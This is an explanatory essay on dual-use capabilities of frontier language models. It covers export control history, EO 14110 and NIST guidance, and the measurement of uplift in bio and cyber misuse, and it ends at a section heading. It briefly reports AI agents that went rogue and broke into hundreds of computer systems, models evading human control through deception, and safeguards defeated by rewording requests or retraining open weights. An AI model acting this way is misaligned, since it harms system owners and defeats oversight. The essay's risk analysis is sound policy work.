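# Dual-Use Capabilities in Frontier Language Models and Their Potential Weaponization

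## Dual use and general-purpose language models

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to continue text and answer questions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and people use them to write, program, study and, increasingly, do scientific research. The same models can provide a good deal of information about biology, chemistry and computer security. A model that helps a vaccine researcher or a network defender might also help someone who wants to spread a disease or break into a hospital's computers.

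Technology with this double character is called "dual-use". The term has two established senses, one from arms control and one from the life sciences, but both predate language models and fit them poorly.

### Goods with civilian and military uses

Governments worried about cargoes that could help an enemy's army long before anyone spoke of dual use. Evans (2014), in *Revising export control lists*, traces the idea to the seventeenth-century Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, who sorted goods into those useful only in war, those useless in war and those useful in both war and peace. Whether a belligerent could seize the third kind depended on the state of the war, and lawyers came to call these goods conditional contraband. A declaration drawn up in London in 1909 turned the scheme into three lists, but states could move goods to a stricter list on their own authority. Because almost anything can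 help an army, a category based on usefulness in war tends to grow, and over the course of the First World War practically all trade became contraband.

Modern export control lists date from the Cold War. In late 1949 the United States and its European allies agreed to coordinate restrictions on exports to the Soviet bloc, and their Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) began work in 1950. CoCom kept an atomic list, a munitions list and an industrial list, which held the goods that officials now call dual-use. Its members disagreed about how much the industrial list should cover. Drawing on the political scientist Michael Mastanduno, Evans describes an American position, strongest in the 1950s and early 1980s, that the West should withhold anything that strengthened the Soviet economy, because the economy supported the military. European governments mostly wanted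 to withhold only goods that contributed directly and significantly to military power. That policy required longer written rules, because officials had to specify exactly which lathes and computers to restrict.

CoCom dissolved in 1994. The Wassenaar Arrangement succeeded it in 1996 and now has 42 member states. It is not directed at a named adversary and cannot block a member's exports. Its members agree on common control lists and then write them into national law. Parallel groups cover nuclear and missile technology, and the Australia Group, founded in 1985 (Australia Group, 2025), harmonises export controls against chemical and biological weapons.

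A dual-use item belongs on the Wassenaar list if it is a major or key element in making, using or improving military capabilities. Under the criteria in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Compilation of Best Practice Documents* (2018), member states should also consider whether non-member countries sell the item, whether members can control its export in practice, whether another regime already covers it, and whether they can give "a clear and objective specification of the item".

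Machine tools are one example of goods controlled by such a specification. *Other arms- and WMD-related goods and technology*, a schedule of United Kingdom legislation, covers tools for cutting metal, ceramics or composites that can be computer-controlled and that position themselves to within 30 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) along any straight axis, as measured under a named international standard. The entry applies whether the tool will cut parts for cars or for missiles, and a licensing officer considers the buyer and the purpose separately. An exporter can tell from the manufacturer's data sheet whether the sale needs a licence.

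The *UK export control list* (2025) sets many more technical thresholds like these, including pumping speeds for vacuum pumps and sampling rates for electronic converters. One entry covers custom-made chips whose function the manufacturer does not know. Even that entry uses measurable criteria, and applies if, for example, the chip has more than 1,500 terminals or runs faster than 3 gigahertz.

This method has already proved difficult to apply to computers. CoCom's 1954 list named "Computors, electronic, other than office calculating machines". As civilian computers spread, officials needed a definition that covered only the powerful ones, but new designs kept falling outside each definition they wrote. They eventually settled on a measure called composite theoretical performance, counted in millions of theoretical operations per second. Evans points out that no company used it, so manufacturers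 had to take new measurements to learn whether the law covered their products. In the 1990s, a change to the list took about two years to go from proposal to national law, long enough for the performance of a typical computer to double. Engineers then learned to link ordinary machines into networks as powerful as any supercomputer, so the performance of a single computer no longer mattered, even though the list now defined it clearly.

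Control lists are still updated at roughly this pace. In December 2025 member states revised entries for lasers and cameras and removed some temperature sensors and underwater viewing systems that they no longer considered militarily significant, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). The European Commission announced the matching update to the EU's list, along with changes agreed in two other regimes, in September 2026, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). Nine months is a reasonable time to update controls on machine tools such as lathes, but developers of language models can release several new versions in that time.

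### Research that could be misapplied

In the life sciences, "dual use" usually refers to the risk that well-intentioned research will produce a result, method or organism that someone else could use to cause harm, rather than to military use of civilian equipment. The World Health Organization took up this problem in 2010 under the name "dual use research of concern", meaning research that is intended to do good but that others might easily misapply. The words "of concern" narrow the category. Most of microbiology could help a poisoner in some remote way, and a rule that covered all of it would stop the field.

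The best-known case came in 2011, when laboratories in the Netherlands and the United States altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass between ferrets through the air. The scientists wanted to know whether the virus could cause a human pandemic and which changes public-health officials should watch for. An American advisory board first recommended that the journals leave out the methods, then changed its mind, and the papers appeared in 2012. The dispute was about sharing knowledge rather than exporting goods, and the same information was both useful and dangerous.

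The US government responded in 2012 with a policy that tied oversight to a list of 15 pathogens and toxins and to seven kinds of experimental effect, such as making a disease easier to transmit. A broader policy replaced it in 2024, and an executive order in May 2025 told officials to revise the new policy. Under all these policies, someone reviews a particular project with a named organism, a planned experiment and a result that an expert can roughly foresee. This kind of review is weakest when experts cannot foresee the result. Evans makes the same criticism of export controls on new organisms, since biologists may be unable to tell whether a new organism causes disease until people have distributed and used it.

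### Why a language model fits neither sense

A language model is a program containing billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers first train it to predict the next fragment of text in a huge collection of books, articles, web pages and computer code, adjusting the weights to reduce its errors. Further training teaches it to follow instructions, hold a conversation and solve problems whose answers a computer can check. Developers aim for general competence rather than building in skills one by one, and then test the model to find out what it can do.

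This reverses the order that a control list relies on, in which a machine tool's accuracy is on its data sheet before anyone buys it. The closest equivalent for a model is its results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The scores depend on how the tester words the question, which tools the model may use and how long it may work. A benchmark can therefore show that a model has a skill, but a failure to find one may only mean that the tester asked badly.

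A state could still write a clear and objective entry for models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations, because a file of weights is a definite object and the number of operations is a definite quantity. A US executive order of 2023 used such a threshold to decide which models developers had to report to the government, though it defined "dual-use foundation model" by other features. Such thresholds have the same problem CoCom had with computers. The amount of computing used in training is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Developers also learn to get more skill from the same amount of computing, so each year a fixed threshold misses more of the models that matter.

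According to Evans, export control rests on three assumptions: that a state can define the item, that it knows whom to keep it from, and that it can keep it from them. All three are hard to meet for a language model. A company that offers its model over the internet serves millions of people it has never met, many of them in its own country, where export controls do not apply. These users receive answers from the model. Existing lists cover "technology", meaning specific information needed to develop, produce or use a listed product, so they could cover a particular answer, but they do not cover the general ability to produce such answers.

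Research oversight is also a poor fit for general-purpose language models. A review board can examine a proposal to alter a virus, but a developer training a model can offer only a general aim, such as making the model better at science. Users will later decide which experiments to ask about. The assessment must therefore address the model's dual-use capabilities, which are skills that serve both beneficial and seriously harmful ends, rather than an object or a project.

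### Some terms for models and safeguards

Frontier models are the most capable models at any given time, and a model that was at the frontier last year may now be a cheap option. With some extra software, a model can work as an agent, taking actions as well as giving answers. It might run a program, read the error message, change the program and run it again, repeating this for hours without a person approving each step.

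How a developer releases a model greatly affects the risk of misuse. Many companies keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests, so the company can monitor for abuse and block users. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. Users can then run the model privately and train it further, and the developer cannot recall the downloaded copies.

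Developers train most models to refuse certain requests, but a refusal does not show that the model lacks the skill. Someone may still be able to draw out the skill by rewording the request or retraining an open-weight model, so evaluators try to measure ability and willingness separately. Many companies also add a classifier, a separate program that flags requests or answers that look dangerous. Refusals and classifiers are both safeguards, measures to keep people from misusing a capable model. Developers' safety frameworks set out which levels of ability call for stronger safeguards.

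### Why biology, chemistry and cybersecurity

Two fields get most of the attention: biology and chemistry on one side, cybersecurity on the other. The reasons differ.

Biology raises concern for two reasons. First, a contagious disease spreads without further effort from whoever released it, and few other things within reach of a small group could kill so many people. Second, biological material can be much easier to get than the uranium or plutonium needed for a nuclear weapon, which states guard closely enough that good advice alone does not take anyone very far. The Australia Group's list includes a bacterium that, as Evans notes, the group itself describes as ubiquitous. Chemistry lies somewhere in between, because civilian industry handles toxic substances every day, but a weapon would require large amounts. Where materials are a weaker barrier, a lack of knowledge and skill has to be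 a larger part of what holds people back, and a language model supplies knowledge.

A language model may not supply enough of the knowledge that biology experiments require. These experiments take place in a wet lab, where people handle real samples and liquids. Much of what a good experimenter knows is tacit knowledge, practical know-how learned by doing and rarely written down, such as how a healthy culture looks or how hard to shake a tube. A model trained on text might have little of this. Researchers disagree about how much this gap protects against misuse, and they study the question by measuring uplift, the amount a model adds to what a person could already achieve.

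Cybersecurity work needs no wet lab because its raw material and its product are both code, which is text. A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets an outsider make it do something its owner does not want, such as hand over passwords. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the program's maker does not yet know about and so has had zero days to repair. An agent looking for such flaws can test thousands of guesses on a computer and learn within seconds whether each one was right. Evaluators in this field therefore often test what a model can do on its own, whereas in biology they are mostly concerned with what a person can do with its help.

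Defenders look for the same flaws as attackers, which has already complicated export control. In December 2013 the Wassenaar states added "intrusion software" to their control list, meaning software that defeats a computer's protections to extract data. They wanted to stop companies from selling surveillance tools to governments that abuse human rights. Technology companies objected that the wording could also cover the tools and reports that security researchers exchange to get flaws repaired.

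### One ability, two uses

The difficulty arises even with ordinary skills, such as working out why something failed. Suppose a student runs a routine reaction to copy a stretch of DNA and gets nothing. She describes her steps to a model and gets back a question about whether the control sample worked, a possible cause in an enzyme left on the bench overnight, and a suggestion to repeat the reaction with a fresh tube before changing anything else. The general skill is roughly to take a procedure, an expected result and an observed result, list the possible causes of the failure, rank them, and choose the easiest test that tells them apart.

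If a shop's website crashes whenever a customer enters a very long name, a language model can read the code, find the line that sets aside too little memory for the name, and explain the mistake. The shop's programmer needs that explanation to repair the line. An attacker could use the same explanation if the flaw also lets an outsider take over the server.

Neither description mentions a weapon, a victim or a purpose, and a more detailed description of the skill wouldn't either. The machine-tool entry doesn't indicate harm either, since 30 micrometres is only a length. But relatively few buyers need a tool that accurate, and an official can look at each sale. By contrast, nearly everyone who works in a laboratory or writes software needs to find faults, often several times a day.

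A question about a failed experiment with a dangerous pathogen looks different from the student's question, and classifiers use that difference, but they can do so only when the user names the pathogen. Someone who describes the failed step but leaves out the organism may send the model much the same question as the student did.

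## What "potential weaponization" means

The student with the failed reaction differs from a would-be poisoner in what she wants, what equipment she has and what she does next. None of these is a property of the model, so a definition of potential weaponization has to cover more than the model's capabilities.

Potential weaponization is the possibility that someone will use a model's capability to cause serious harm, whether or not anyone has done so. This potential depends on what the model can do, who might use it, what tools and materials they can get, and which safeguards stand in the way, so it can change even if the model does not.

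"Serious" needs a cut-off. The computer scientist Stephen Casper co-authored *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center on how such an attack might come about. In an interview with Pazzanese (2026), *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Casper defines a major terrorist attack as one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Some laws on frontier AI use similar figures.

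### Misuse, misbehaviour and warheads

Actual misuse has already happened. For *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) interviewed former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram, who said they had begun using AI years ago. Juelich also describes a test by the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's audit agency, in which ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when investigators prompted them. No terrorist took part and nobody was harmed, so the test is evidence of potential weaponization, not actual misuse.

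Attempts fall somewhere between the two. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* (2026), David Stiefel discusses a September 2026 report in which Anthropic, the developer of Claude, described misuse it had detected and disrupted. He concludes that the debate is no longer about whether anyone would try. That is fair, but an attempt is evidence of people's intentions, not of whether the model's help would have been enough.

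Weaponization is separate from a model's own tendency to do harm. Pazzanese reports that agents built by four large developers, including OpenAI and Google, went rogue in 2026 and broke into hundreds of computer systems belonging to companies and governments. When an agent breaks into a computer and nobody wanted it to, the fault is in its own behaviour, and the remedy is training and supervision. If a criminal told it to break in, it may be working just as its user intended. People confuse the two cases partly because they can involve the same skill.

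Weapons specialists also use "weaponization" in a narrower sense, for the stage of a weapons programme between production and delivery. In a nuclear programme, this means turning fissile material into a device that a missile or aircraft can carry. Potential weaponization in the broad sense can arise at any stage. A model that helps with planning or laboratory work may contribute to serious harm even if it can't help with weaponization in the narrow sense.

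### The definition in Executive Order 14110

The best-known legal definition in this area comes from *Executive Order 14110*, a US order on AI that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). Another order revoked it on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, but its wording is still worth reading closely.

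The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that had at least tens of billions of parameters (also called weights) and was useful in a wide range of contexts. The model had to be trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, such as predicting the next fragment of text. It also had to perform at a high level, or be easy to modify so that it did, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

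The order gave three examples of such performance: substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting vulnerabilities automatically; and evading human control through deception. The third example concerns a model's own tendencies and has little to do with weaponization by a user.

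The drafters wanted to classify models by their underlying capabilities, so the wording about modification extends the definition to what a model could potentially do. A developer could not avoid the definition by showing that the released model performed badly at dangerous tasks if a little further training would make it perform well. Adding safeguards did not exempt a model either, because the order expressly included models supplied with technical measures to stop users from exploiting the unsafe capabilities.

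That was sensible for a rule about which models a government should know of, but it left two gaps. First, the order did not specify who would modify the model. Anyone with suitable hardware can retrain a model whose weights are public, but only the developer or a thief can freely retrain one kept on a company's servers, so "easily" means something different in the two cases. Second, apart from mentioning non-experts, the definition tied serious risk to tasks without saying who would perform them, as if a task were equally risky whoever attempted it and whatever other resources they had.

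### NIST's answer, and the trouble with counting operations

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote voluntary guidance for developers under the order. The second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1, 2025), came out in the same month as the revocation. It keeps the order's definition of the model but treats the risk differently, stating that misuse risks "are not a function of the model alone". They also depend on malicious actors' motives, resources and constraints, the applications companies build the model into, and society's defences.

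NIST explains that harm to the public often comes at the end of a chain of tasks, and a model may help with only some of them. Controls on physical materials may matter much more than anything the model does, and a criminal may already have a better tool. The draft therefore concerns marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what exists without it. A developer could find that its model meets the order's definition and still conclude under NIST's draft that the added risk is small, because the order classifies models while the draft assesses situations.

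The order's computing threshold for reporting was a stopgap that officials could apply before anyone had measured a model's skills. It was 10^26 operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

The order's reporting threshold of 10^26 operations has aged quickly. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Other models may have used more, but if the order were in force, several of the most capable models in the world would fall below its threshold. The paper is mainly about pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the initial stage of training. Pretraining loss does not depend on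 the later stage, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, so a limit based on loss alone could miss the kinds of skills that matter for misuse.

NIST had already warned that it is uncertain how computing and model size relate to misuse risk. A newer order, number 14409 of 2026, sets up voluntary government oversight of "covered frontier models" but does not require licensing. The Congressional Research Service describes the order as treating advanced systems as potential dual-use tools.

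### From "the model can" to "the model is dangerous"

People often move from a test result to a conclusion about danger in one step. The inference needs at least five premises:

1. The model can do the task.
2. The task is a real bottleneck, meaning that people who want to do harm fail for lack of it.
3. Some actor has the motive and all the other means.
4. That actor can obtain the model's help.
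5. Equal help is not available elsewhere.

A single actor must meet all of the last three conditions. They are not met if only a government has the laboratories, only a cult has the motive and only a skilled hacker can get past the safeguards.

The claim that a model can do the task usually rests on a test of something else. NIST cautions that cheap early benchmarks may suggest dangerous capabilities that more realistic tests don't confirm. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's specialised program for predicting the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold was a major scientific advance, but several studies found its predictions less useful than experimentally determined structures for computer-based drug design. This objection weakens somewhat as models improve and tests become more realistic, but it can't disappear, because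 nobody can ethically run the final test, which is to build the weapon.

Peppin and colleagues put the most emphasis on where the bottleneck lies. They describe a "biorisk chain" that runs from a malicious intention to an idea, then to biological data, a living organism, culture and testing, and finally release. Finding information is an early step, and someone who has it still needs materials, equipment and practical skills. The paper cites estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the skills and access required. If the hard part is the laboratory work, even an excellent plan written by a model doesn't remove the main obstacle to building a weapon.

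This objection is weaker if a model can also help with the laboratory work. Peppin and colleagues acknowledge the suggestion that models might troubleshoot experiments, but found few studies of it. They quote OpenAI's judgement that its o1 models of 2024 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat but could not replace the hands-on skills a novice lacks. Laboratory trials, discussed later, have since tested this. The objection is in any case much weaker for cyberattacks, which need no wet lab.

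The argument that a model could help someone make a weapon is strongest for people with some training, some money and one or two gaps that the model could fill. Experts with good laboratories already have most of what they need, and angry novices lack too much besides the model. There may be very few people in between who also want to kill strangers. Boko Haram is a violent organisation with motive, money and an interest in AI, but using AI in day-to-day operations is far from making a biological weapon. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, predicts that the effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the main uses.

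Whether the actor can obtain help depends partly on other people's choices. The Belfer Center paper examines how particular mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a first major attack, and ends with nine falsifiable predictions. On this view, a capable model behind good safeguards need not be dangerous, and blaming a model's capability for an attack excuses the people who released it carelessly. But safeguards on one model do not make the world safe, because an attacker needs only one adequate model and will not choose the best-protected one. Casper expects that a very large AI-enabled attack would probably involve either a poorly safeguarded model on a company's servers or an open-weight model.

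Casper also co-authored the 2024 paper by Peppin and colleagues, which found that the available evidence did not support the popular fears. The two positions are compatible because Peppin and colleagues were assessing the models of that time, and they warned against dismissing the risk from later ones.

The remaining question is whether people could get equal help elsewhere, especially from the internet. Peppin and colleagues reviewed four early studies of whether language models help people plan biological attacks. The one that reported a clear danger used small groups of students and did not compare the models with ordinary web search. Studies by the RAND Corporation and OpenAI, with 45 and 100 participants respectively, made that comparison and found no statistically significant advantage from using a model. Anthropic reported a "minor" advantage but gave too little detail to judge it.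 These results were a good reason to doubt the alarm of 2023. They were weaker evidence that models made no difference, because small studies can miss a real effect and the models tested are now long out of date. Uplift studies are designed to measure how much models add to the help people can get elsewhere.

"Elsewhere" also includes other models. If five companies release equally capable models, each can truthfully say that its model adds almost nothing to what the other four offer, even though together they may have added a great deal. Comparing a model with everything else on the market is therefore a good way to decide whether withdrawing it would help, but not whether the industry has made the world more dangerous.

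### A calculation with invented numbers

Treating the premises as simply true or false hides how much each one matters. Peppin and colleagues recommend analysing the whole chain instead, and a toy version shows why. Suppose an attack has four stages: planning, production, obtaining materials and carrying it out. Suppose someone who tries has a 0.5 chance of getting through planning, then 0.05 for production, 0.4 for materials and 0.5 for the attack itself, each given success so far. All these numbers are made up. The chance of success overall is

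0.5 × 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.005,

or one in 200.

If this person uses a model that is excellent at planning and raises the chance of success at that stage from 0.5 to 0.9, the product becomes 0.009. If they instead use a model that barely improves planning but coaches them through production, raising that stage from 0.05 to 0.2, the product becomes 0.02, four times the original. The planning model improves its own stage more (by 40 percentage points against 15) but has a much smaller effect on the outcome. Even a perfect planner could only double the overall chance, because planning already succeeded half the time, while perfect help with production could increase it twentyfold.

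If someone cannot obtain the materials, their chance of completing that stage is zero, and so is their overall chance of success, however good the model is. Controls on materials are based on this reasoning.

P is the chance that one attempt succeeds. For n independent attempts with the same P, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − P)^n.

| Situation | One attempt | Ten attempts | A hundred attempts |
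|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| Planning raised to 0.9 | 0.9% | 9% | 60% |
| Production raised to 0.2 | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| Materials unobtainable | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A model can also raise the number of attempts, for instance by making people believe they could succeed. At the original odds, increasing the number of attempts from ten to forty gives an 18 per cent chance of at least one success, almost the same as ten attempts with the production coach. An evaluation that measures only how well participants perform will miss this effect.

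The result depends heavily on the independence assumption. In practice, stages are connected, since someone skilled enough for production probably also knows how to get materials. Attempts are connected too, because a hundred groups may all fail for lack of the same ingredient. Some stages can also be retried easily. If the attacker could make ten independent tries at production before anyone noticed, the chance of getting through that stage would rise from 5 to about 40 per cent, without any improvement in skill. Retries are slow and expensive in a laboratory but often quick and cheap in software, so the same success rate per try can lead to very different overall chances of success in the two fields.

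*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models the risk that an individual or a very small group starts an epidemic. The model multiplies estimates of how many people have relevant training, what share could make a virus in a laboratory, how many of those would get past the authorities, how many would try in a given year, and how often an attack would spread. It also estimates the deaths. If AI enabled an additional 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates to do the laboratory work, and also helped with planning, the estimated chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent a year, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

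In this model, the number of people able to mount an attack grows elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk grows only about sevenfold, because most of the newcomers belong to groups that Righetti judges much less likely to try than biologists with doctorates. This difference between the growth in capability and the growth in danger is consistent with the five premises.

The estimates are very uncertain. Righetti's 90 per cent range for the baseline runs from 0.02 to 1.4 per cent a year, a factor of 70, and overlaps with the range for the AI scenario (0.15 to 13 per cent). Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the work and gave somewhat lower figures, with the median rising from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent. There are hardly any past attacks to check either set of figures against. The model is more useful for showing which assumption people disagree about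 than for its final number.

### Three hard cases

A capable model that nobody has misused still has the potential, by definition, but its clean record may be evidence that the potential is small. The strength of that evidence depends on how many people have tried to misuse the model and whether anyone would have noticed. In the invented example, a hundred attempts without a model would all fail 61 per cent of the time. With the production coach, they would all fail only 13 per cent of the time, so a hundred known failures would be some evidence that the potential is small. If nobody has tried, the clean record is almost no evidence of what would happen if someone did. In 2024, Peppin and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had used an AI biological tool to cause real harm, which could have been because the tools were incapable of it or because nobody had tried.

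A model trained to refuse is a harder case. Under the executive order it still counted as dual-use, since it retained the capability. Under the definition here, its potential for weaponization depends on who is asking. The potential may be close to zero for someone who gives up after one refusal. For someone persistent, it may be nearly as large as if the model had no refusal training, because, as NIST observes, models often comply once an adversary rewords the request. The auditors' success with four leading chatbots supports this. Classifiers, account blocks and user vetting also reduce the potential without removing the capability, though each can fail.

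When the weights are public, most of those protections are lost, and users can often remove the refusals with further training. The order's phrase about easy modification fits this case best. A model that can't do the task, or does it no better than a search engine, isn't dangerous just because its weights are public. But after release, the developer can no longer correct a wrong estimate of the model's abilities by changing the safeguards or withdrawing the model. If someone later finds a better way to draw out those abilities, the potential for weaponization rises for every downloaded copy, and society has to respond in other ways, such as controlling materials, repairing software and policing.

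Publishing a capable model also affects how later models are assessed. Once the model is free to download, it counts as help available elsewhere, so a later model of equal skill adds little by NIST's measure, even though the total danger has not fallen.

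## Uplift: what a model adds to a person's abilities

Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with a model than that same person could have achieved with other available tools. Any claim about the risk a model adds depends on this comparison, which is counterfactual because nobody can observe both situations for the same person. If a student plans an experiment both with and without a model's help, what she learns the first time affects the second.

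Researchers can estimate uplift with a randomised controlled trial. They decide by lot who may use the model, so the groups should differ on average only in their access to it, and then compare the groups' scores. The result is an average effect, which may hide a few people whom the model helped enormously. For rare crimes, those few may matter more than the average.

Organisations use "uplift" to mean different things. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), RAND uses the word for any gain in human performance, and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) uses it for help with harmful tasks. OpenAI rarely uses the word, and when it does, it means changes from one model version to the next, with no people in the comparison. The guidelines include a template for a complete claim, which specifies the people, the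 task, the kind of AI access, the size of the change and its uncertainty, the comparison group and the period. A claim such as "the model doubles what a novice can do" specifies only the people and the size of the change.

### The uplift ratio

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring uplift as a ratio:

U = (score of people with AI) / (score of people alone)

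People working "alone" may still use search engines, documentation and other ordinary tools. A U of 1 means the model made no difference, and a U of 5 means that people scored five times as high with it. A second formula, the synergy ratio, compares the pair with whichever of the two does better unaided:

S = (score of people with AI) / (the higher of people alone and AI alone)

A study that reports both ratios must test people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. Suppose people alone score 0.2, the model alone scores 0.6, and the two together score 0.5. Then U is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, but S is only 0.5/0.6 = 0.83. The participants gained a lot from the model, but would have gained more by copying its answer unchanged. If the model alone scored 0.3 and the two together scored 0.5, S would be 1.67, and the participants must have contributed something of their own.

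Testing only the model would be much cheaper, but it would not show how much better people do with the model than without it. A model that scores 0.6 adds little for people who already score 0.6 with a search engine. A good score also does not show that users can make use of the model's ability. They may ask the wrong question, fail to recognise the right answer or follow a mistake that the model states confidently. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers with experience of uplift studies. One of them expected little uplift for someone who had never used generative AI, and possibly much more for the same person six months later. Red teaming, in which testers try to draw dangerous answers out of a model, has a similar gap. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that it usually ends when the model produces harmful text, before anyone has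 asked whether a user could do anything with it.

If people score zero without the model, U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a "novel-capability flag", a sign that the model has enabled someone to do what they could not do at all, and recommend the highest level of scrutiny. That makes sense if the true unaided score is zero, but a small trial can record zero when the true score is higher. If one novice in twenty could do the task unaided, a comparison group of ten would still contain no successes about 60 per cent of the time, and a single success in the group using the model would then make U infinite.

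Vaccaro and colleagues also argue that a ratio lets researchers compare very different tasks because it has no units. This works only if a score of zero means none of the ability. Suppose reviewers score plans from 0 to 10, and the average is 2 without the model and 4 with it, so U is 2. If the same reviewers had used a scale from 1 to 11, the averages would have been 3 and 5, and U would have been 1.67.

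### Ratios and differences

Suppose a model raises one group's score from 0.05 to 0.20 and another's from 0.40 to 0.70. The first group has the larger relative improvement (fourfold, compared with 1.75-fold), but the second has the larger absolute improvement (30 percentage points, compared with 15). Which improvement is more worrying depends on what the score measures.

If the measure is a person's chance of completing one stage of an attack, the ratio between the chances with and without the model matters, because the overall chance of success changes by the same ratio. In the earlier four-stage calculation, raising the chance of completing the production stage from 0.05 to 0.20 quadrupled the overall chance of success.

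If the score measures a plan's quality, and a plan works only above a minimum of, say, 0.6, the typical member of the first group is still far short after the fourfold improvement, while the typical member of the second group exceeds the minimum. In that case the level people reach matters most, and the difference is a better guide to it than the ratio because it shows how much closer to the minimum the model has brought them. Averages can still mislead, since a mean of 0.20 could come from a group in which everyone scores 0.20 or from one in which a quarter score 0.80 and the rest score zero. Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting the raw scores and the share of people above the minimum.

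The choice also affects whose uplift gets noticed. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a U of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that should cause concern. A group that already scores more than 0.2 on a scale that ends at 1 cannot reach that threshold. This kind of rule can therefore detect help for novices but would miss almost all help for experts.

### Which baseline?

The baseline is the set of tools and help that the comparison group may use, and changing it can alter the result as much as changing the model. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several possible baselines, including human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date such as 2023, the developer's own previous model and a competitor's model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews developers' safety policies and finds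 them inconsistent about whether they use pre-AI or post-AI baselines.

The dispute matters because a baseline that includes the latest models changes with each new release. Suppose people score 0.10 on a task using only a search engine, and three successive models raise the score to 0.20, 0.36 and 0.60.

| Help available | Score | U against the previous row | U against search only |
|---|---|---|---|
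| Search only | 0.10 | – | – |
| First model | 0.20 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Second model | 0.36 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Third model | 0.60 | 1.67 | 6.0 |

If a developer had promised stronger safeguards for any model that more than doubled people's scores, none of these models would trigger them when compared with its predecessor, even though people now score six times as high as they did with search. Each model adds more points than the last (10, then 16, then 24), but the ratio of each score to the previous one falls. One of the researchers Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this a "boiling frog" problem.

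A forum post, *marginal risk is bs*, adds that a developer can make each step look small by splitting the growth across more releases. Ten releases with increases of about 20 per cent each would produce the same sixfold growth. The post suggests limiting how fast the added risk may grow, which would at least remove the incentive to take smaller steps.

A search-only baseline stays fixed, so a threshold written one year means the same thing the next, and the measured uplift includes everything AI has contributed. But the baseline is becoming artificial, because search engines now show AI-written answers above their links, and people who use a chatbot every day may be less practiced at working without one. It also exaggerates what a developer could prevent by withholding a single model when similar ones are available.

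Comparing a model with the developer's previous one is the easiest option, because the developer has full access to both and may already have data on the older one. This is a reasonable way to decide whether a new model has changed enough to justify a full study, but it does not measure how dangerous the previous model was.

For a decision about release, the best open-weight model is a more reliable baseline than a competitor's hosted model, because an attacker can count on having a copy, while the competitor may later restrict access to its model. Williams and colleagues found that at least six developers' safety frameworks refer, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models. They doubt that a company can measure a rival's model and safeguards accurately enough to justify relaxing its own safeguards. They add that two models with slightly different strengths may do more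 harm together than either could alone, and that one careless release could lead many companies to lower their safeguards at once.

Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. The comparison is a little unfair to AI developers, since passengers gain nothing by switching from a safe airline to a dangerous one, whereas an attacker can choose among all available models. A decision about withholding one model therefore requires a current baseline, but a capability threshold requires a fixed one. A trial could provide both by comparing a group using the new model with a group using only search, as the fixed baseline, and a group using the best open-weight model, as the current one.

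Researchers also have to enforce the baseline they choose. In a drug trial, the comparison group can't easily get the drug, but in an uplift study anyone with a phone can open a chatbot. Doing so raises the comparison group's score and makes uplift look smaller than it is. Paskov and colleagues report remedies such as restricted laptops, monitoring, and an amnesty after the study in which participants can admit to cheating so that researchers can exclude their data. The model can also change during a study. One interviewee noticed a model starting to refuse more requests although its name hadn't changed. Over a three-month study, such a change would mean that researchers were comparing different products.

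### The threshold exceedance framework

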